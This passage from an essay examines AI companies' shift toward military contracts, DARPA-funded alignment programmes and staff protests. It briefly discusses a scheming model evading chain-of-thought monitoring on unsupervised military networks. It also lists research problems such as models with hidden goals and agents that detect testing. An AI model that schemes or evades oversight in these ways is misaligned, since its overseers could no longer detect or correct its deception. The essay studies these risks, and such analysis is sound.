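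In the essay, Turner reports Hassabis's view that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", so it was better for trusted people to take part in decisions. Turner replies that these people face the same pressures as a board, with less transparency, and that their presence had not produced a single binding limit. The lack of binding limits is strong evidence about the Pentagon contract, though outsiders cannot know what Google would have signed without those people involved.

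Turner also asked how people who had signed the 2018 pledge could stay at Google. The pledge never defined "support", so signers could argue that selling a model without banning its use in autonomous weapons is different from supporting such weapons. Turner answered that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google had given up the power to restrict uses that it knew its customer wanted. He thought signers should explain why staying was consistent with the pledge, renounce it openly, or leave.

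Turner's other argument was about losing control of AI. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Google's specialists cannot do this on an isolated military network, and the Pentagon may have nobody trained to do it. A scheming model would then be poorly supervised while it had access to powerful people and infrastructure. The argument also applies to Anthropic's earlier deployment, since Anthropic could not see what Claude Gov was doing, and it would apply even if the Pentagon accepted both of Anthropic's red lines. It supports training military monitors, as Turner suggests, or sending in cleared safety researchers, as OpenAI promised.

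Several people left their jobs over the contracts. Fortune reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left. Turner left DeepMind after Google signed. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Dean left Google in August, on the day Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public connects it with the Pentagon. Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) describes other troubles at DeepMind at the time.

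### Objections to any military work

Anthropic's red lines would not have satisfied other employees. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Her own work was civilian, so she had no military task to refuse. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who had quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Liguori did not want to work for a company that helped kill people, or to build technology that made it easier "to escalate the brutality of war".

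In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified contracts. Turner signed, although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line. Fortune (2026) reported that an open letter to management against military use had about a thousand signatures by early May. One practical advantage of refusing classified work over forbidding particular uses is that a company can check whether it has kept the rule.

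Staff at DeepMind's London office also tried to form a union. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% supported seeking recognition in a vote among the office's members of the Communication Workers Union. The result is weak evidence of opinion across the whole office, and Google pointed out that employees in general had not voted. According to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, the campaigners wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old commitment against AI weapons and surveillance tools. Some also wanted individual employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

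Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies. OpenAI went further, arguing that the American military "absolutely needs" strong models because its adversaries are adopting AI. A country that expects an attack has reason to want the best tools, and a pacifist has to accept that refusing them may leave people undefended. But a general need for defence does not justify every war in which a government may use the tools. Liguori objected not only to war but also to specific governments and contracts, which OpenAI's argument does not address.

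### Objections to coercing a supplier

Some of Anthropic's supporters did not object to military AI but thought the government should not ruin a company for declining a contract. Scott Alexander took this position in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He answered the suggestion that good citizens owe the military their support by saying that the social contract consists of the country's laws, which include freedom of contract and of conscience. He added that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic to help, the company should obey or accept the punishment for civil disobedience. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that the right was outraged when the Biden White House emailed social networks asking them to reconsider certain posts, yet the Trump administration was now threatening a company with a wartime production law.

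Employees of rival laboratories supported Anthropic's lawsuits in a legal brief. Dean signed it, as did 18 people from DeepMind. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company, because it had withdrawn in 2018 and they feared it might do so again. Turner thinks this contributed to a delay in Google's deal.

Well-known critics of autonomous weapons did less than Turner had hoped. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket", and the audience voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. According to Turner, the organisers promised to poll members but never did. One reason they gave him was that Anthropic had already announced it would not yield.

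OpenAI opposed the coercion of Anthropic but accepted the Pentagon's terms. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every laboratory the terms OpenAI had received. OpenAI presented its deal as a way to reduce the conflict, but the deal also gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude on the day of the ultimatum, which made it easier to punish Anthropic.

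### Which demands the companies met

Public criticism had its clearest effect at OpenAI, which added the ban on surveillance using purchased data within days. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" got less than they asked for on weapons. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, and Google's may not be binding.

Google accepted classified work, and it has not restored its old exclusions or ended its military contracts. But in February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So the company could still turn down a project that was plainly a weapon, though its reviewers cannot reject uses of Gemini that they never hear about.

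In May Google declined to recognise the DeepMind unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The talks did not satisfy the unions, and John Chadfield of the CWU said that "management has refused to come to the table". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had not yet been held when Steinhorn interviewed two union supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), published on 1 December. If the unions win, they will negotiate for about 1,200 people. But British law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the unions could negotiate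 a right to refuse military projects only if Google agreed to discuss one.

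## Defence money for alignment research

A company that sells a model to the Pentagon can try to limit how it is used, but a researcher who takes a defence grant usually can't do the same with their work. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, mostly produces papers and code, and once these are public any army can use them, whether or not it funded them. The debate over grants has therefore focused more on whether refusing the money does any good, and how much the money influences the research, than on permitted uses.

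### Benjamin Kuipers's refusal

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, has refused military funding since the late 1970s and explained why in a 2004 essay. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and did two years of civilian service. After finishing his doctorate at MIT in 1977, he spent a year on DARPA-funded research into cognitive maps, the knowledge of space that people use to find their way around. He found that the agencies most interested in this work wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles, and he did not want his life's work to contribute to war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the question more urgent for him, because he thought that military action created new threats and that only non-violent methods could protect the country in the long run.

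He disliked missiles, but he also refused military money for research he considered good. Trinity News, an Irish student newspaper, quotes him as saying, "Certainly there is virtuous research funded by military agencies." He refused that funding because he saw his refusal as a "testimony" that had to be clear and visible to be useful. If he had turned down missile work but accepted money for rescue robots, he would have had to explain the difference every time, and his colleagues might not have noticed that he was refusing anything.

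Kuipers turned down some very tempting offers, according to Trinity News, and had to rely on civilian funders. He still became chairman of the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, but the same rule can limit other people's careers more. Bryson (2016), in *Why I took military funding*, recalls that when she was finishing her doctorate in the early 2000s, battlefield robotics was the only work in her part of AI that the United States was funding. She moved to England largely for that reason. KCUR (2014), a Kansas City radio station, reported that it was hard to find an academic roboticist who had never taken military money.

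The standard reply to people like Kuipers, that someone else will do the work, is much older than his essay. In November 1983, *How to Decrease the Chances of Total Destruction* (Heliotis, 1983) urged computer scientists on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to refuse military research money. Someone replied the same day that whoever took the money instead could read the refuser's publications and "pick up where you left off". They added that if the military was foolish enough to fund research that did it no good, a scientist helped humanity by taking the money.

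This is a good reply to someone who hopes to stop a particular weapon. It is less effective against Kuipers, who was trying to influence other scientists and could succeed even if a colleague took every grant he declined. But few roboticists seem to have followed him. The reply also assumes that plenty of people can do the work, which is truer of robotics than of alignment.

Kuipers later took up a problem that the AI safety community would recognise. The University of Michigan's *Preventing the AI-pocalypse* (2017) reports his warning that a robot pursuing a goal people have given it makes many smaller decisions on the way, and that its programmers may not have foreseen them all. In 2017 he spoke on a panel that the Future of Life Institute hosted in San Francisco. He has since retired and works on ethics for robots, according to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*. In 2026 DARPA was offering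 money for research on much the same problem he had warned about.

### AICRAFT

Early that year AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, invited researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a small DARPA-funded project. AE Studio thought most alignment researchers had more ideas than they had time or engineers to test. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a managed team of engineers for two weeks. The researcher would spend about four hours in total advising the team, and the engineers would work at least 60 hours. Each researcher would get a $1,000 stipend and a final report. AE Studio would recommend the most promising trials to DARPA for a three-month extension.

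Applications closed on 27 March. They took under ten minutes and consisted mainly of a 500-word summary of the idea. AE Studio particularly wanted risky ideas that an employer or a charity would not support.

Six trials of 60 hours each add up to about nine weeks of work for one engineer, so the first round was unlikely to produce much science. AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, and argued that its success would help justify government funding on a scale that private donors could not match.

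The reasoning was that an army cannot field an AI system that pursues hidden goals, or that behaves well in tests and differently in battle. Armed forces therefore need, and can pay for, solutions to problems that alignment researchers already work on, even if officers describe those problems differently. DARPA made a similar case in June, when it published a list of research problems for a larger programme. *AI Forge* (2026) says the problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so private companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored".

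Armies clearly need reliable AI, but they don't always wait for it. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in 2025, when nobody could rule out hidden goals in any leading model. DARPA's programme is better evidence for AE Studio's argument, since it shows that at least one part of the Pentagon will pay. Government money also comes from outside defence. The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for alignment research, and the first round supports 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

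### The objection on LessWrong

AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong, where a "strongly anti-war" commenter wrote that no AI safety forum should welcome it. The commenter compared the company to an oil firm recruiting people for greener drilling at an environmental conference. The commenter argued that armed forces are the worst possible users of AI because they want it to be dangerous, and that aligning an AI to an army lets the army make it as dangerous as possible and still control it. The commenter concluded that an AI needs to do more than what its owner wants, and should also have firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law.

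Amodei's red line on fully autonomous weapons shows why this objection deserves an answer. He drew it because the models were unreliable, so successful alignment research would remove it. But unreliable weapons also kill people, often people who were not the intended targets, and a method for catching an AI that deceives its operators would be as useful in a hospital as in the military.

Mike Vaiana of AE Studio replied sympathetically that he had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain because he couldn't be sure the fly wasn't suffering. But AICRAFT used category 6.1 money, which is for basic research, and he likened it to a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). He acknowledged that DARPA also funded applied work, but said this project was not part of it. He argued that even someone who fully shared the commenter's values had no reason to stop AICRAFT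 unless they wanted to stop all basic alignment research.

Another, harsher commenter accused the objector of caring more about "clean hands" than about results. The commenter argued that the Pentagon would build AI systems with or without alignment researchers, and would build worse ones without them. They also called the demand that AI have moral principles "a wish", since it came with no method. That criticism was hasty, because companies already train models to refuse some requests. AE Studio itself, however, thinks such training only changes a model's behaviour and leaves the underlying model unaligned.

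People told Heliotis and Kuipers that others would do the work, meaning that refusing changes nothing. The "clean hands" argument, like the 2013 objection to the whistleblower pledge, is that refusing does harm. This holds only if alignment researchers are scarce and hard to replace, and if the Pentagon uses what they find. The first condition is probably true, but it is harder to judge from outside whether the Pentagon uses the findings, particularly for a project in which each researcher contributes four hours.

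This argument also conflicts with AE Studio's own. AE Studio told researchers that armies can't field unaligned systems, while its defender in the comments expected the Pentagon to field them anyway. If armies wait for reliable systems, alignment research lets them use AI in more dangerous ways sooner, and the anti-war commenter has a point. If they don't wait, researchers who stay away leave them with worse systems, but armies also have less reason to spend heavily on alignment. Armies may wait for some systems and not others. The Pentagon has not waited to use language models for analysis and planning, but it may be more patient with fully autonomous weapons, which usually need senior approval.

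### What Pentagon grant calls ask for

Vaiana's reply depends on basic research being separate from military use. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the Pentagon treats that separation. They downloaded 46,175 calls for research proposals from the American government's public grants database and picked out the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

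That is too much for three people to read, so Widder and colleagues used software to find the interesting parts. They searched for particular words, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, and sorted passages into 40 topics according to which words tended to occur together. The grouping revealed programmes that the Pentagon reissued regularly. They then read selected calls closely, including three long-running series that the Pentagon classes as basic research.

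The calls often mixed basic and applied aims. The call for the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research in bold type and defined basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but immediately added that the work must relate to long-term national security needs. The programme also aimed to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim field artillery. Another basic-research call, for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered a route to further money for applied work. Some calls covered both basic and applied research and hardly distinguished between them.

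Widder and colleagues concluded that the label gives scientists "moral wiggle room", which lets them think of their work as unconnected to war while they shape their proposals to suit the military. They also found that calls over the years repeatedly followed a pattern they name the "one small problem" caveat: praise for the progress of some military technology, then a remaining difficulty used to justify another round of research. AICRAFT's pitch is similar, with alignment as the remaining difficulty.

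The study has limits, some of which Widder and colleagues acknowledge. They examined funding calls, which show what an agency hopes to buy, but not the contracts that followed. They also chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, so the study does not show what share of basic-research calls mention the battlefield. And a scientist may add a sentence about national security, then do the research they had already planned. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that category 6.1 money comes without a military purpose.

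The comparison with the NSF is weak for the same reason. As the mathematician Thurston explains in *Military funding in mathematics* (1987), other science was supposed to go through the NSF after Congress restricted the military to mission-related research in 1969. Even when the military and the NSF fund the same theorem, they do so for different reasons.

Vaiana's reply is more persuasive when it makes an argument that holds whatever the Pentagon's motives are. If a published method for detecting deception is good for the world when the NSF funds it, it is equally good when DARPA does. An opponent then has to show that the source of the money changes which methods people look for or what happens to those methods afterwards.

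Bryson's case offers another defence of taking the money. In 2008 the US Air Force's basic-research office invited her to apply for a grant to study cultural variation. An acquaintance asked how she could consider work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that her work might already do so without her knowing, because she put her software online. The acquaintance, who studied the evolution of language, shouted that she did so because nobody could use that research for good or ill. The core of Bryson's proposal to the Air Force came from her own research on the same subject.

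Bryson called basic research a myth but still accepted the grant. She thought many Afghans and Iraqis had died because American planners failed to understand how cultures differ, and she wanted the planners to understand this better. She had earlier turned away from battlefield robotics because she did not believe that taking humans out of war made the world safer. Alignment researchers could justify defence grants in the same way, by saying that they want armies to have AI that people can control. They would then have to defend that purpose, and could not treat the army's plans as outside their concern. The anti-war commenter on LessWrong, who cited American actions in Iran and Venezuela, would still disagree with them, but about whether that purpose is a good one, which is the right question.

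### Who chooses the topics

Some evidence suggests that defence money changes what researchers study. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the direction and culture of natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech, changed when the Pentagon moved from patient funding to frequent scoring on benchmarks. A 2026 University of Michigan report criticising the university's partnership with Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also concluded that money from security agencies redirects whole fields.

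AICRAFT left the choice of topic to the applicants. When LessWrong users asked what kind of idea would win, Vaiana said that AE Studio was judging the proposals and did not want to restrict the approach. One user had asked whether DARPA wanted to make today's language models a little more reliable or to align AI that can outperform human programmers, since these aims favour different proposals. AE Studio could pick the first six projects, but any extension depended on DARPA.

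AI Forge, the larger programme, works the other way round. DARPA runs it with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian government office that tests models. The White House had already named its three areas in 2025: interpretability (the study of why a model does what it does), control, and robustness against attack. A workshop in January 2026 settled the detailed problems. DARPA says the workshop brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. Its account does not mention university researchers, who are meant to do the work.

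Even so, much of the list could have come from the AI safety community. It includes models whose learned goals differ from what their makers intended, agents that notice they are being tested, and secure sandboxes for untrusted AI. *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, a notice on LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a step towards getting alignment research into military systems. Widder and colleagues describe this sort of relationship as mutual, because researchers' ideas also shape what the military asks for.

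Some of the problems come with part of the answer already decided. One is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing after deployment as it takes in new data. An enemy could use that data to corrupt the system gradually. DARPA holds that the benefits "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A scientist who suspected that armies should not deploy them at all would be arguing against the premise of the grant. Similarly, the sandboxes must contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness".

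None of the 15 problems in the June list is about when a system should refuse its operator. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure, and tools that steer a straying agent back to what the operator intended. In 2002 Yudkowsky doubted that a DARPA grant would leave room for an AI to object to a war, and this programme leaves no such room. DARPA has a separate programme, ASIMOV, on whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical rules. According to The New Republic, DARPA allotted ASIMOV $5 million in its 2024 budget request and planned $22 million for 2025.

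By November the organisers had published a second list, with a fourth area, assurance. Missions come up more often in the new list, for instance in a question about how to keep authority over agents "as mission objectives change". But the list also includes control of AI systems that do research autonomously, which many safety researchers consider one of the most important problems.

### Publication rights and results

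AI Forge's projects count as "fundamental research", which in American policy normally means that scientists can publish and share the results. The programme also expects teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence. Anyone may then use it, including China's army, so the programme cannot give the United States a lasting monopoly on safer AI. That is an advantage for someone worried about losing control of AI anywhere in the world.

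The rules on who can take part are stricter. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one of the published problems. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. Every foreign participant needs approval before the team presents its idea, which NSF grants do not ordinarily require. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million for a year's work. Of the 13 government sponsors listed on the programme's website, 11 are military or intelligence bodies. The 129 participating institutions include the two universities where Kuipers spent most of his career.

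The research may be open and basic, but its sponsors plan to use it. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA tells AI companies that taking part will help them gain credibility in national security and prepare their systems for high-stakes missions.

Much less is public about AICRAFT. A LessWrong user asked whether the researcher, AE Studio or the government would own the results, and what a researcher would have to do before publishing them. The user also pointed out that a useful result might be code or a training method, while the only output promised in the announcement was a report. No public answer has been found.

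Other institutes have taken defence money with less argument. The Topos Institute in California applies abstract mathematics to software and AI. Its *Supporters* list includes DARPA and the Air Force's basic-research office, alongside Jaan Tallinn, who signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity close to the AI safety community. The list gives no sums, dates or conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the defence grants affected the institute's choice of problems. But the list does suggest that some donors who fear advanced AI don't regard Pentagon money as disqualifying. It also raises a doubt about AE Studio's claim that AICRAFT was DARPA's first direct contact with alignment researchers, though that depends on how much of Topos's work counts as alignment.

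AE Studio is already trying to sell its research to the government. It advertises that three defence and intelligence marketplaces have judged its work "awardable", which means that agencies may buy it but doesn't show that any has. One listing is for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, a method that appears to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model that developers can switch on or off. A company could use this to keep instructions for nerve agents out of a public chatbot, and an army could presumably use it to make the same knowledge available.

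AE Studio expected to choose its six researchers by the end of April, so the two-week trials could easily have finished by the summer. No published results have been found, and the company's website listed none in November. The trials may have been late, or they may have disproved the ideas quickly, which was one of their purposes. AI Forge had no active projects in August. There is no public example yet of an alignment method from either programme.

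## Why positions changed: five explanations tested

Between 2024 and 2026 several leading AI companies went from restricting military work to competing for it. People usually offer one of five explanations: the companies needed money, they feared China and had seen the war in Ukraine, their models became useful to armies, people moved between the companies and the security agencies, or the government put pressure on them. All five are plausible, but they predict different things about who should have changed first, and when. These are the main dates to check them against:

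| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google gives up Project Maven and rules out weapons work |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic allows exceptions for selected government agencies |
| February 2025 | Google removes its list of excluded uses |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all have prototype agreements |
| By February 2026 | Google, OpenAI and xAI accept "all lawful uses"; Anthropic refuses |

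The companies made two separate decisions, and an explanation can account for one but not the other. In 2024 and 2025 they agreed to work with the military, and by early 2026 most had also given up much of their say over how it used their models.

### The need for revenue

If the companies changed their positions for money, the ones that needed it most should have changed first, and defence should bring in a noticeable share of their income. They should also have dropped their limits once keeping them became expensive.

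The order in which the companies changed their rules fits the idea that they needed money, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on investors, changed theirs before Google, which had a very profitable advertising business. But the sums involved are too small to fit it well. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* calculates that the $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is 0.8% of the company's reported annual revenue of $25 billion. Even that figure is too high, because the Pentagon initially committed only a hundredth of the ceiling.

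Anthropic's figures are similar. In March 2026 its head of public-sector sales told a court that the company would lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, 2026). Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, so the Pentagon's share was under 1%. By the third quarter the company was taking in $16.8 billion in three months (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), so $150 million was less than a day's revenue.

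Dubach, a commentator, estimates in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that government customers of all kinds provide 5% of OpenAI's revenue, 2% of Anthropic's and 53.7% of Palantir's. The gap is so wide that, even if these estimates are far off, losing government customers would put Palantir in serious trouble but not the AI companies.

The companies may have been thinking of future income. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, González's paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, argues that large technology firms and their investors benefit from defence contracts worth billions. According to Common Dreams' report on the paper, the five largest military contracts that major technology firms won between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. Much of that was for cloud computing, which OpenAI and Anthropic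 don't sell.

Contracts for AI itself grew later. Brookings (2026) found that American agencies' commitments to AI contracts rose from $261 million in 2022 to $675 million in 2024, and to $7.2 billion in its 2026 figures. The most those contracts could eventually pay rose faster, from $355 million to $4.6 billion and then to $91.8 billion. An executive in 2024 would therefore have seen potential payments about seven times as large as the money committed.

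The hope of future contracts explains more than current income does, but it does not explain why Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines. Its executives expected public-sector sales to reach several billion dollars within five years, and insiders told Axios that staying on the blacklist would cost the company tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts. The refusal did bring in some customers. Quartz reports that downloads of Claude rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, and its executives were telling a court that they might lose billions.

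### China and Ukraine

Every company could read the same news about China and Ukraine. If that news changed their policies, the companies should have changed them at about the same time, soon after a particular event, and some opponents of military work should have started to support it.

OpenAI kept its ban for almost two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Google kept its exclusions for almost three. The argument about rivalry with China is even older. Defence officials used it against Google in 2018, but Google still left Maven.

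AI researchers did not find the China argument very persuasive in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Respondents rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage various issues over the next ten years. Of 13 issues, the risks of competition between the United States and China came last, at 1.8. The American public had given them 2.5 in a 2018 survey. Zhang and colleagues note that some researchers may have thought the risks real but doubted that careful management would help.

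A second survey asked more directly what would change people's minds. For the CSET (Georgetown) report *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. Only 160 replied. The survey asked which of nine factors would make them more willing "to work on a DOD AI grant or contract". Of those who already felt positive about such work, 40% chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% (three people) of those who felt negative. In this small sample, a foreign threat mostly encouraged people who were already willing. The invasion of Ukraine may have had more effect than a hypothetical threat, but the survey came too early to measure it.

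Fear of China seems to have been a sincere motive for some executives. The revenue Anthropic says it gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party was probably more than the Pentagon was paying it in a year, so Amodei's talk of defending democracies was not just a way to win military contracts.

Google's change in February 2025 is the best case for the China explanation. Hassabis said that capable models were now available from Chinese developers, and about two weeks earlier, on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one that rivalled the best American models. But Donald Trump returned to office the same day, so the timing fits the government-pressure explanation equally well.

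### Models that armies could use

A company gives up almost nothing by banning military use while no army wants its product. If positions changed because the models became useful to armed forces, we would expect companies to have reconsidered their bans when armed forces started trying their models, and the company with the most useful model to have faced the strongest demands.

This explanation fits the timing of the 2024 changes better than the others. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Pentagon experimented with its models through Microsoft that year, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, when it was already working with DARPA. The explanation also helps explain why the mailing lists of 2000 to 2003 discussed the subject so abstractly, since hardly anyone on them had anything to sell to an army.

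However, the companies did not wait for large orders. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) still described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. Heavy use came later. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million defence staff had adopted GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Dubach reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, compared with an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. The larger figure seems to cover more kinds of equipment, though.

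Claude's usefulness also helps explain why the Pentagon fought so hard over two exceptions. Insiders told Axios in March 2026 that Claude was "vastly better for warfare" than its competitors, which might need months to come close. The Intercept, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American forces used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", even after Hegseth had banned it. Amodei said, when asked, that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

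Anthropic's usefulness to the Pentagon gave it only temporary bargaining power. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models.

Project Maven is the main evidence against the explanation that positions changed because AI became useful to the military. Image recognition was already useful to the Pentagon in 2017, but Google withdrew from the project because staff objected. Usefulness explains when a company has to decide about military work, but not what it decides. Google was able to refuse the work in 2018 partly because the engineers who objected were hard to replace.

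### What AI professionals thought in 2019 and 2020

The old surveys suggest that staff were never as united against military work as the Maven protest made them look. This weakens the explanation that positions changed because staff went from opposing all military work in 2018 to favouring it by 2024.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on particular military uses of AI. Each person saw two of three uses, and answered on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support):

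| Military use | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

OpenAI's old ban was stricter than the average researcher's view because, on a plain reading, it covered logistics. Dropping the ban in 2024 brought the company closer to researchers' 2019 views. The "all lawful uses" clause then allowed much more than those researchers had supported, since the law permits some autonomous weapons.

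The same researchers mostly approved of Google's decision not to renew Maven: 59% supported it and 9% opposed it. They also trusted the military much less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States gave the American military 0.73 for developing and using advanced AI in the public's interest, while the public gave it 1.56. (One of the survey's funders was the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science.)

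Aiken and colleagues asked a broader question, about "an AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract". Of the 140 people who answered, 38% felt positive about working on one, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The researchers also described a project to some respondents and asked if they would work on it. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing. Of the 19 asked about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat, eight (42%) were willing. The researchers did not ask about autonomous weapons, so their results don't contradict the strong opposition that Zhang and colleagues found.

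The Georgetown survey had a 4% response rate, so its figures are only a rough guide. Aiken and colleagues call them "a first step" and warn that people who did not reply may have felt differently. Both surveys were conducted before ChatGPT, the invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon contracts. No comparable survey of AI researchers or company staff from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The petitions and the union vote at Google count only people who chose to take part.

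Survey answers may also differ from what people do. In 2019, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only a handful of people are known to have resigned over the contracts of 2026. Those contracts were not openly for weapons, so the others may not have thought their employer had decided to do such work.

Even a perfect survey of employees would not show why executives acted. Employees usually answer about work they would personally do. Executives also have to consider investors, customers and officials, and they can go ahead with a contract most of their staff dislike if enough people will do the work. Google's managers gave in to about 5% of the workforce in 2018, but signed a classified agreement in 2026 despite a letter from more than 600 employees. A poll of the whole staff might have given the same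 result in both years.

### Changed minds and new arrivals

The fourth explanation is that the personnel changed. If so, companies should have changed their rules soon after hiring people from the security agencies, and people who stayed in their jobs should have kept their views.

At the companies, most appointments of national security figures came too late to explain the change. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined its board that June. Anthropic made the first exceptions to its usage rules in June 2024. A year later Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington defence think tank, joined the trust that can elect most of its directors. Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, lists national security among the areas of expertise the trustees are meant to have. Such appointees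 probably helped the companies win and manage defence work that the companies had already decided to do.

Movement in the other direction, from AI safety into national security, began earlier. 80,000 Hours was steering people towards the Pentagon by 2017, and CSET opened in 2019. By the time the companies changed their rules, some officials already knew the AI safety community's arguments, and some members of that community were comfortable with the security agencies. This may have made cooperation easier, but there is no direct evidence that it led any company to change a rule.

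Hassabis is the clearest example of a leader whose position changed. He obtained the 2014 promise against military use, signed the 2018 pledge, and announced the end of Google's exclusions in 2025, though he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Goertzel, who had marched against the Vietnam War as a child, had changed his position in a similar way by 2009. Yudkowsky changed his mind about halting AI research, but there is no record that he did so about defence money. Altman ran OpenAI before and after it dropped its ban on military use, but the company's rule is weak evidence of what he believed.

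Many of the others were new to the argument. Aschenbrenner called for AI companies to work with the military in his first major publication on the subject. Amodei is not known to have objected to military work early on, and when he wrote about it at length in 2024, he wanted democracies to be militarily superior. Russell and Tegmark have opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2015, and Kuipers has refused military money since the 1970s.

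A growing group's average opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 members oppose military work, and 900 people join, of whom 30% oppose it. Opposition falls from 70% to 34%. The AI safety community grew from a handful of people to thousands, so newcomers probably account for much of its apparent change in opinion, though nobody has the data to say how much.

Resignations have the same effect inside companies. When Turner and Liguori left DeepMind, the remaining staff became slightly more favourable to military work on average. People who dislike weapons may also avoid joining employers that help to make them. Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked on Pentagon projects felt more positive about them, but the survey cannot show whether the experience persuaded them or they had been willing from the start.

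### Pressure from government

If government pressure caused companies to change their positions, the changes should have come after threats from officials, and the company under the most pressure should have conceded the most.

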